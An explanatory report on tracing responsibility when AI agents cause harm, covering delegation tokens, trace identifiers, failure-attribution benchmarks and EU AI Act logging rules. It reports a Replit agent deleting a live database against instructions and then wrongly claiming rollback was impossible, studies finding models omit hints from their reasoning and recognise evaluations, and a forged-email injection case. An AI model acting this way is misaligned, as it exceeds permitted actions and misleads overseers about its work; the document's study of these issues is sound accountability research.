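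In an invented case with four links, a manager tells her agent to pay the overdue invoices by Friday. The agent reads her mailbox and finds a forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks. It updates the supplier's bank details and passes the invoice to a second agent in the finance department. The second agent instructs an outside payment service to send £18,400, which goes to the forger.

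| System | What happened | Entry with borrowed logins | Entry with separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | First agent reads the forged email | Manager opened message | Assistant agent opened message, for manager |
| Supplier database | First agent changes the bank details | Manager changed bank details | Assistant agent changed bank details, for manager |
| Finance system | Second agent releases the payment | Finance administrator released payment requested by manager | Payment agent released payment, at assistant agent's request, for manager |
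| Outside payment service | Service sends £18,400 | Company account sent £18,400 | Payment agent sent £18,400, under authority that began with manager |

Every entry in the third column correctly names the account that was used. An auditor reading the entries in order will see a manager open an email, redirect a supplier's payments to a new bank account and request a payment to it. That looks like fraud, and the manager is in much the same position as a subpostmaster with a shortfall. She can say that her agent did it, but the logs do not mention an agent. Tamper-evident signatures and hash chains would make later changes to these entries detectable, but would not add the missing record of the agent.

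The manager would be better off than Misra if her employer had kept the agent's transcript. But the transcript may belong to the agent's supplier, and she would need somebody to look for it before she lost her job.

### Separate identities and delegation tokens

The first remedy is to give each agent its own account, linked to a named person but separate from that person's account. Horizon shows why this works, since the engineers' insertions were recognisable when they carried their own counter number. A separate account also lets the company shut down a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee.

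Svoboda, whose company sells software for managing such systems, adds a rule for how much an agent may do. Its authority should be the overlap of three sets:

A = D ∩ U ∩ P

Here D is what the person has delegated, U is what they are currently allowed to do, and P is what company policy permits in the circumstances. Suppose the manager can approve payments of up to £50,000 and delegates those up to £20,000 to the agent, while policy forbids payments to bank details that changed within the last two days. The £18,400 payment falls within D and U but outside P, so the software would hold it. If the manager moved to another department and lost her right to approve payments, the agent would immediately lose it too.

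Other systems still need a way to check what the manager delegated. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose doing this with three signed digital documents, called tokens. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do. For the manager's agent, it might contain:

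| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who delegates | The manager, as identified by the company's login service |
| Who acts | Assistant agent 17 |
| Permitted action | Request payment of invoices |
| Limits | Existing suppliers, no more than £20,000 each |
| Where it is valid | The finance system |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Signature | Proof of who issued the token and that nobody has changed it |

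The finance system checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits before it acts, and keeps the token with the log entry for that action. It should also make the agent prove that it holds a private key matching the token. Without that check, anyone who stole the token could use it, much as OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had left exposed.

People usually give instructions like "pay the overdue invoices" rather than stating permissions in this form. South and colleagues suggest that software translate such instructions into fixed rules, which a person can then review. The translation may be wrong, but an auditor can at least see later which rules the finance system enforced.

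When the first agent hands the task to the second, it should pass on a narrower token, in this case for one payment of £18,400. An internet standard for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, already has a way to record the handover. The new token names the person and, nested inside one another, the agents that have acted:

```
on behalf of: manager
acting now:   payment agent
              └── acted before: assistant agent
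```

The same standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which the token names only the person and the receiving system cannot tell that anyone else is involved. A borrowed login is impersonation in this sense. In delegation, the nested names of earlier actors are for information only. A service decides whether to allow a request based only on the person and the current actor, so it may accept the request even if an agent earlier in the chain should never have been involved.

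### Trace identifiers

Tokens establish authority, but an auditor also has to find the matching entries in four logs. Software engineers already match log entries in a similar way to find the cause of a slow web page. In a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, the first system creates a random 32-character trace number and sends it with its request. Each later system keeps that number and adds a shorter one for its own step, along with the number of the step that called it. A search for the trace number then finds every entry, and the step numbers show which step called which.

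The share-trading database described earlier does the same job with order numbers, but brokers must report those by law. Trace numbers are voluntary, and nobody signs them. A system can drop the number, start a new one or copy one from an unrelated task. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces because that is enough to find out why a page is slow, but it is not enough to find out who sent £18,400 to a forger.

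### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Most agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. It defines how an agent finds out which tools a server offers, calls one, and receives the result. Any agent that supports MCP can connect to any tool that does, so Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, repeats the protocol's own comparison with a USB-C port.

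The protocol has become much better at controlling access. Its release of 28 July 2026 added enterprise-managed authorisation, which lets a company decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems, using the login service it already uses for employees, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. Duraphe writes that connecting an agent before then was "closer to trust than to policy".

MCP does much less to help anyone who has to investigate afterwards. According to Duraphe, it had no built-in standards for tracing and logging as of September 2026. In the invented case, the company could establish that the payment agent had permission to use the payment service, but the protocol would not guarantee a record of what the agent asked for, or a number connecting that request to the manager's instruction. Developers can put a trace number in an optional part of each message, but the receiving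 server does not have to store it or pass it on.

This gap matters more because of one of the protocol's security rules, which says a server must not forward an agent's token to another service. The rule is sensible because a forwarded token lets one system pose as another and confuses the logs, but the server then needs its own credential for the next step. If it uses a general company account, the next log contains only that account, not the manager or her agent. A nested token would preserve the chain if the next service accepts one.

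### A valid token and a wrong payment

Suppose the company has all of this but no rule about recently changed bank details. The payment is under £20,000, goes to a supplier on the list and is made before Friday. Every signature is valid. The tokens prove that the manager gave her agent permission to pay invoices of this kind, but not that she knew about the new bank details, intended this payment or understood how much she was allowing when she clicked "approve".

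This is still a large improvement on the borrowed login. The record now shows that an agent changed the details, so the auditor knows to check the agent's transcript and can find the forged email there. The manager may still be partly to blame for letting an agent act on unverified emails, which is a different accusation from theft.

People may treat a valid token as proof of more than it shows. An employer could argue that the manager was responsible for the payment because she signed. In England, a criminal court would also start by presuming that the system that issued and checked the token had worked correctly. To rebut this, the manager would need the login service's internal records, which she does not hold. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how a person affected by a fault can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. According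 to Parallel Parliament, she also raised concern about keeping the presumption when AI systems routinely produce plausible but false information.

Such a fault occurred in 2023, when hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge login tokens. They read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department, whose staff noticed because they had paid for more detailed logs. Anyone who controls a signing key can create entries in another person's name, as Fujitsu's engineers could in Horizon. An administrator of the login service at the manager's company may be able to do the same without stealing a key. It would help if the manager's own device signed each delegation with a key that the company cannot copy, and if she received a record of every token issued in her name.

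### Where the chain stops

A chain of tokens can be followed only as far as the first system that does not support the scheme. If the outside payment service accepts only a company password, its log will record the company but not the agent, even if every earlier system supported the scheme. If each of four systems had an 80% chance of supporting it, independently of the others, the whole chain would be intact only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

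A partial chain is still useful. The company could trace the payment from the manager to the second agent and match the last step by amount and time, much as investigators joined records by hand after the Flash Crash. Matching works for an unusual sum like £18,400, but it works badly for one of 10,000 identical requests, or when the missing participant is in the middle and starts several tasks of its own. Companies can reduce the problem by refusing important requests that arrive without a chain, but they will lose customers until most other companies have joined.

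### The case against identifying every agent

The more agents carry an identity that leads back to their users, the more their records reveal about those people. If every agent carried one, anyone who could combine the records could see which illnesses a person's agent looked up, which lawyer it wrote to and which political group it joined. A government could use them to find its critics. People can read most of the web today without giving a name, but those who use agents to read for them would lose this on websites that refused unidentified agents.

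Some of this is avoidable, because OpenID Connect already allows a login service to give each website a different identifier for the same person, so that two websites cannot easily match their records. An investigator with legal grounds could ask the login service to connect the identifiers. But the login service itself may see every place where the agent signs in. Existing cryptographic methods would let an agent prove that some person is accountable for it without revealing who. If nobody can undo that concealment, though, an investigator cannot identify the person after a harm.

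It seems reasonable to require identification when an agent moves money, changes somebody else's records or enters into a contract, but not when it only reads public pages. Banks and employers already need to know whom they are dealing with for the first kind of action. The distinction is imperfect because an agent can do harm with what it reads, and the forged payment began with an agent opening an email. But that email was in the company's own mailbox, where the company could identify the agent without a universal scheme.

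## Experiments on finding the responsible step in an agent's record

Even if the company that paid £18,400 to a forger had kept everything, including the tokens, the trace numbers and both agents' transcripts, someone would still have to read them and decide whether the decisive mistake was trusting the forged email, changing the supplier's bank details or releasing the payment. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often software can find the decisive step from the full record. On failures that nobody staged, good methods from 2026 name the exact step about a quarter to half of the time.

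### Which agent, and when

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, turned the problem into a standard test with Who&When, a collection of 184 records of failed tasks from systems in which several AI agents work together. In each record, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

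The study tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for an error. The model read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining record contained it. The main accuracy results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

The best method depends on whether the goal is to identify the responsible agent or the responsible step. In later tests of the same three methods, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that reading the whole record at once identified the agent in 54.3% of records but the step in only 12.5%. Reading step by step identified the agent in 35.2% and the step in 25.5%.

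Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, get considerably better results by having the model work out what each step relied on. Their software links steps that depend on each other, such as a tool request and its result, or a figure and a later calculation that uses it. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks the model which correction would have made the task succeed.

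In one record, a web-browsing agent fetched a film ranking at step 12, and another agent compared two rankings at step 16. The answer at step 19 was that five films appeared in both, but the correct number was six. The missing film, *Demon Slayer*, was in the table the first agent had fetched, so the error was in the comparison. DeFA and the human annotators both identified step 16 as the responsible step.

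All the results below are for the 184 original records and use the same 2026 model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Using a newer model does little to help the simplest method find the exact step, so most of DeFA's advantage there probably comes from tracing dependencies. But an investigator who only wants to know where to start reading would do almost as well with the simplest method. DeFA may also not be the most accurate method for finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method had the best step accuracy among those it compared on both parts of the collection. It also finds that every method is much worse at identifying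 the step than at identifying the agent.

Whether these figures are good enough depends on what the diagnosis is used for. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that learns from failed runs, and that system's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with its usual method. A developer can work with diagnoses that are often wrong, because checking a wrong one takes only some time. An employer deciding whom to discipline needs much more accurate diagnoses. Even with DeFA, the investigator would accuse the wrong agent in about 28 of every 100 failures.

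### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers need many failed runs with known causes, but human annotation is slow. *Who&When Pro* (2026) therefore generates such runs with software, which replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error, and lets the run continue until it fails. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known faulty step.

Scores are usually much higher on planted errors than on natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (*RecordRoute*, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the decisive error. It found the exact step in 90.9% of planted failures but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another collection, TraceElephant, where random guessing scored 8.7%. The best language model in their comparison scored 23.9% on TraceElephant, but the language models were all older ones that anyone can download,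 so a current model might well do better.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| RecordRoute | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The last two rows come from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which used a collection of both planted and natural failures. Its classifier uses only the words in each step and never compares one step with another, so it can't detect, for example, that an agent declared a book ready to be placed after an earlier step had failed to find it. On the full mixture, the classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%, because it outscored GPT-4.1 on planted errors by about as much as it trailed on natural ones. The planted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may explain some of that difference.

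Xu and Gao traced some of the high scores to a side effect of planting errors. In one system within Who&When Pro, the agent's reasoning text stopped after the faulty step, so always picking the last step with any reasoning would be right in 310 of 311 runs. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to depend on this pattern. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

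RecordRoute may have a similar weakness, because it also scores each step separately by its words and fragments of words. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems it had not seen in training, it found 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than a rule that always picks the last step (49.4%). A high score on planted errors is not good evidence that a method would work for investigating a real incident.

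The program is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for picking out a single step. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, its first choice was right 37.5% of the time, but its top three included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. A person could then read three steps closely instead of the whole record.

### When people disagree

All these scores treat the human annotation as correct. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured how well people agree by having three annotators label each of 486 failed runs. On customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, agreement on the critical step was 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On programming tasks averaging 120 steps, it fell to 0.67, and in about 8% of those runs no two annotators agreed well enough to produce a usable label.

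Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness or fatigue. But a long run can also contain several mistakes that could reasonably be called decisive. If one agent misreads a figure and another skips the check that would have caught it, correcting either step would save the task. Under the usual definition, the misreading is the decisive mistake because it came first. That rule is convenient for a test, but it is a weak reason to excuse the second agent's developer.

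### Recovering authorship without a log

Investigators sometimes have only the finished text. Nian, Cao and colleagues propose preparing for this by hiding a signal in the text as agents write it. Each agent has its own secret key, which makes some word choices slightly more likely than others. The auditor holds a register of the keys, slides a window along the text and calculates how well each stretch matches each key. For agent *a* and a window of *w* tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce), the score is

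f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)]

where x_j(a) measures how well the token at position *j* fits that agent's key. A lasting change in the best match suggests that a different agent took over.

In texts by four to six agents, the hidden signal made it possible to assign between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models that guessed from style and content alone got less than a third right. The signal had no significant effect on how well the agents did their tasks.

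Knowing who wrote a passage is easier than knowing who caused a failure. When the researchers removed every agent's name from the Who&When records, methods without the signal named the responsible agent in only 0 to 4.2% of cases, because the records no longer contained any names to choose from. With the signal, accuracy rose to between 21.5 and 24.5%, still well below the 33 to 54% that the same methods achieved with the names in place. The signal improved accuracy in finding the exact step by only one to four points.

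The scheme also requires operators to give their agents keys and register those keys with an auditor before anything goes wrong. Without that, it could not have identified the agent that opened invented accounts on GitHub. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test it against people who try to remove or forge it.

In the email case, the signal might show that the first company's agent wrote the message, but the home address came from the second company's reply. If the first agent wrote the address out again, it would carry that agent's signal. A home address is also probably too short to analyse on its own. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery cannot establish whether an agent followed a policy, or repair a record that someone has altered.

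### A list of events without the links

The order of events in a log does not reliably show which earlier outputs each step used. An agent may use a file it created 40 steps earlier, and two neighbouring steps may be unrelated. If the software did not record these links as the agent worked, an investigator has to infer them.

In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that uses ordinary logs to link an agent's steps. It first looks for exact matches, linking two steps if one produces a file and a later one opens a file with the same name. It never treats a later event as the source of an earlier step. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as a value or search term that appears in one step's output and a later step's input. A language model reviews these possible links and suggests corrections. The software keeps the exact, possible and model-suggested links separate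 so that a person can judge them differently.

In a physics task, the agent's log was a long list of calculations. The reconstructed graph showed that several independent quantities fed into one constant, which the agent used to calculate two energy shifts and the final answer. An error in that constant would have affected everything after it, and this dependence is hard to notice in a list.

Weak links can easily be wrong. If "12 March" is a delivery date in one reply and an invoice date in another, matching the date cannot show which reply the agent used. Wu and colleagues have so far marked the true links by hand in only ten logs, 234 links in total. They describe the first results as promising and are still working on a full evaluation. For now it is safer to save the links during the run, as the provenance systems described earlier do, and to infer them for old logs that lack them.

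### Changing one thing and running it again

Most of these methods have a model read a finished record and predict what would have happened if one step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the record is not enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

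In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's analysis of a large set of attacks on agents, replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. This high share reflected the design of the test, because its designers had also used service replies in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The data did not establish whether service replies were any more dangerous than local files.

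One recommended way to test a suspected cause is to save a run partway through, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and let it continue. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it added facts about the maintainer to Mythos 5's summary and watched whether it still attacked. In another experiment, ChainSWE, coding agents fixed a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when they started each bug from a corrected copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code as earlier work had left it. An investigator who read only the later agents' records might have blamed those agents for failures that began in the earlier work.

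The saved copy has to behave like the original run, and researchers can easily get this wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved file had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The experiment involved no language model. The final grade was the same in every case, so a researcher who compared only final grades would have missed the problem.

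This would be even harder for companies in a real incident. The first company in the email case could save its own agent's state, but not that of the second company's agent or database. It could replay the second company's original reply to test how its own agent responded to it. But it would need the second company's help to find out how the second agent would have answered a more careful request.

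### Putting a number on responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, turn the same idea into a measure of how much each party contributed:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here *p* is a party such as a developer or a company, ω is the harm, τ is what happened, and τ₋ₚ is the same events with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose the forger was certain to receive the £18,400 given what happened, but would have had a 10% chance if the first agent had not changed the bank details. The contribution of the party answerable for that agent is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

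The next step divides responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Each party's share is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Anything left over goes to institutions, such as those that set standards, certify systems or compensate victims. The maker of Matthias's elevator contributed to the executive's loss but could not have foreseen it, so its share would be zero.

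The formula fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two companies hold the home address of a woman who has moved away from a violent former partner. On the same morning, each company's agent emails him the address, and either email would have been enough for him to find her. Both companies could have foreseen the danger.

Without company A's email he would still have found her, because company B also sent one. A's contribution is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and B's is zero for the same reason. Hu and colleagues include a rule that no party with a real and foreseeable contribution may escape responsibility, but it applies only when the contribution is above zero, so both companies get a share of zero and all the responsibility passes to institutions. Institutions have to bear it only if they had the power to close the gap and failed to, so there may be nobody who has to bear it.

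This result is hard to accept, since each company escapes responsibility only because the other made the same mistake. Who&When's definition of a decisive error has the same weakness. If either of two errors would have ruined a task on its own, correcting only one would not have saved it, so neither counts as decisive.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It considers every order in which the parties could have joined in, works out how much each adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. Let v stand for the probability of harm when only the named parties act. For company A,

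φ_A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If A comes first, it raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1. If it comes second, it adds nothing, because B has already caused the harm. A's value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and B's is the same.

| What caused the harm | Hu and colleagues' contribution (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A sent the address | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both sent it, and either email was enough | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
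| A sent the street and B the house number, and he needed both | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley value gives each company half in both the second and third rows, which seems a much better answer than zero. But in the second row neither company could have prevented the harm on its own, while in the third either could have. The contributions defined by Hu and colleagues do differ between these rows, although the rule of proportion fixes only the ratio between the companies' shares, not how much is left for institutions.

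The division also depends on whom one counts. If company B had sent the address through two agents and each agent counted as a separate party, each of the three agents would get a third, and B would be responsible for two thirds of the harm. If companies were counted instead, B's share would be half. Neither calculation shows which way of counting is right, or whether A's employee ordered the email while B's agent fell for a forged request, which most people would consider important. When two fires merge and burn down a house, American courts have often held each person who started one liable for the whole loss, so a party responsible for half of the cause does not necessarily owe half of the damages.

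Someone also has to estimate the probabilities in the formula. Hu and colleagues call it "a theoretical anchor" and do not expect anyone to observe κ directly. In their preliminary experiments, software read the beginning of an agent's run and estimated the risk that the run would fail, using warning signs such as an early return to the homepage and repeated clicking. Its predictions were much better than chance, which could help people stop a run in time. But the formula also needs the risk of failure without a particular party, and as the dispute over the 2010 crash showed, nobody can rerun a real market without one of its traders. When Hu and colleagues trace a badly aimed search to a developer who set no limits on searching, they are making a judgement about the developer's effect, which the software did not measure.

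### An agent's explanation of a deleted database

An investigator could also ask the agent what happened, but its answer may be wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

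Lemkin could confirm from the database that the agent had deleted the data, as it admitted, and he could test its statement about the rollback, which was wrong. He had no way to check whether anything like panic had played a part. When asked why it did something, a language model produces new text from the conversation so far, and an apology that mentions panic is a likely continuation whatever led to the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted the whole explanation because part of it was true, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

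### Does stated reasoning reflect what drove an answer?

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives later, because the text can influence what the model does next. But this reasoning can still omit something that affected the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

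These models are old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the arithmetic is still useful for reading transcripts. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and that the model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it was influenced and never otherwise. If the model mentions the hint, the investigator can be certain that it influenced the answer. If the model doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%. An agent not mentioning a motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive was absent.

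A second problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute's earlier tests found a figure of 2% for the older Mythos 5, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, its transcript can accurately record that run and still be a poor guide to how the model will act for customers.

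### Why keep the reasoning anyway

The experiments by Xu and Gao suggest that an agent's reasoning is worth storing even if it is unreliable. With the reasoning in the record, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56 to 59% of runs from one system. When the researchers deleted the reasoning, accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, to between about 11 and 15%.

The errors in those runs were planted, which may have made the reasoning unusually revealing. But the three models seem to have used what the text said. They had not learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, and rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference to the two models tested this way.

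Reasoning text can help even when it is wrong, as Mythos 5's invalid arguments about the maintainer did. An investigator should treat it as a source of leads, and check each one against a record that the agent did not write. Suppose the first agent in the £18,400 payment case had written in its reasoning that the manager confirmed the new bank details by phone. The auditor could ask her and check the company's call records. If there was no such call, that would be a good reason not to blame the manager for the agent's claim, though it would not explain why the agent made it.

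## What European law requires to be recorded, and what happens when the record is missing

Apart from share traders, few of the companies in the earlier cases were legally required to keep a detailed log. The European Union's AI Act will change this for some of them from December 2027. The Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, sets a minimum retention period of six months, and gives people who suffer harm no right to see the logs.

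### Logs, overseers and incident reports

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help people notice when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use. The Act lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Other providers have to work out for themselves which events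 serve the Act's purposes, and might leave out approvals, for example.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

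An inspector can check for a stop button more easily than for an overseer's awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* uses Article 14 as its main example of a requirement that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily address. Even awareness may not be enough, as Uber's distracted safety drivers showed. When an agent works across companies, the stop button halts the deployer's system but does not recall an email or reverse a change in another company's database.

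Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but does not mention automation bias.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the deployer's is nearly identical. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This condition matters a good deal for AI agents because, if a company rents an agent that runs on the supplier's servers,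 the supplier may hold nearly all of the log and the company little more than the conversation on its screen.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

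Providers must report the harm if their system is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance counts indirect causes too. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report instead. Freshfields writes that this includes cases where the provider has not answered within 24 hours. Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first.

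The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The logging and oversight duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems were also postponed, so providers probably have nothing to report under it until those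 dates.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers update AI agents so often that few will stay exempt for long, but a simple program for scoring loan applications might.

One of the EU's main stated reasons for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards matter because the Act is so general. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard,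 on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on logging, transparency and human oversight as still in development.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent its draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the July amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. That seems right for logging, because the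 amendments changed the date but left the duty as vague as before.

The draft standard makes the duty more specific. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the log until people can identify the harm and attribute it. That is a much better rule than keeping it for six months. But the draft defines traceability in terms of what an authority or the provider needs to verify that the system worked as intended, and the definition does not include the people the system may have harmed.

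On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because the drafters are deciding much of the law's practical content.

### Firm C finds out after eight months

Suppose firm A, a wholesaler, uses an AI agent to vet its suppliers. On 1 March 2028 the agent queries a company-information tool run by firm B about firm C, a packaging supplier. The tool returns an insolvency notice for a different company with a similar name. The agent cancels A's orders from C and marks C as insolvent in a list that A shares with other buyers. C loses several customers and learns the reason on 1 November.

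The agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The high-risk fields in Annex III include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (summarised in Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Examples are analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The list includes checking a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The classification does not depend on how much autonomy the agent has or how many organisations its actions pass through.

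A company can also make an ordinary agent high-risk by changing what it is used for. If A told its general office agent to rank job applicants, A would become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, with all of a provider's duties. Many companies experimenting with agents could do this without noticing.

The table compares C's case with one in which the same agent wrongly reports that a person applying for credit is bankrupt. It covers only duties under the AI Act, on the assumption that no exemption applies. Tax or accounting law may require some of the same records.

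| | Agent vets firm C | Agent assesses a person's creditworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's supplier | No duty to keep a log | Keeps the logs it controls until at least 1 September |
| Firm A | No duty to keep a log | Keeps the logs it controls until at least 1 September |
| Firm B | No duty to keep a log | No duty, unless its tool is itself a high-risk system |
| What may be gone by 1 November | Everything | Possibly everything |

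The last cell is marked "possibly" because six months is a minimum. A lawyer could argue that an appropriate period for such a system is longer, because people often learn late why they were refused credit. Until the standard is final or a court decides the point, A can't know how much longer.

Even if the logs survive, the Act gives C no right to them. C could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider, but it does not have to pass them on. A person whom the agent assessed could ask A to explain the system's role in the decision, which is useful but gives only A's own account. A firm that deletes logs too early risks a fine, payable to the state, of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

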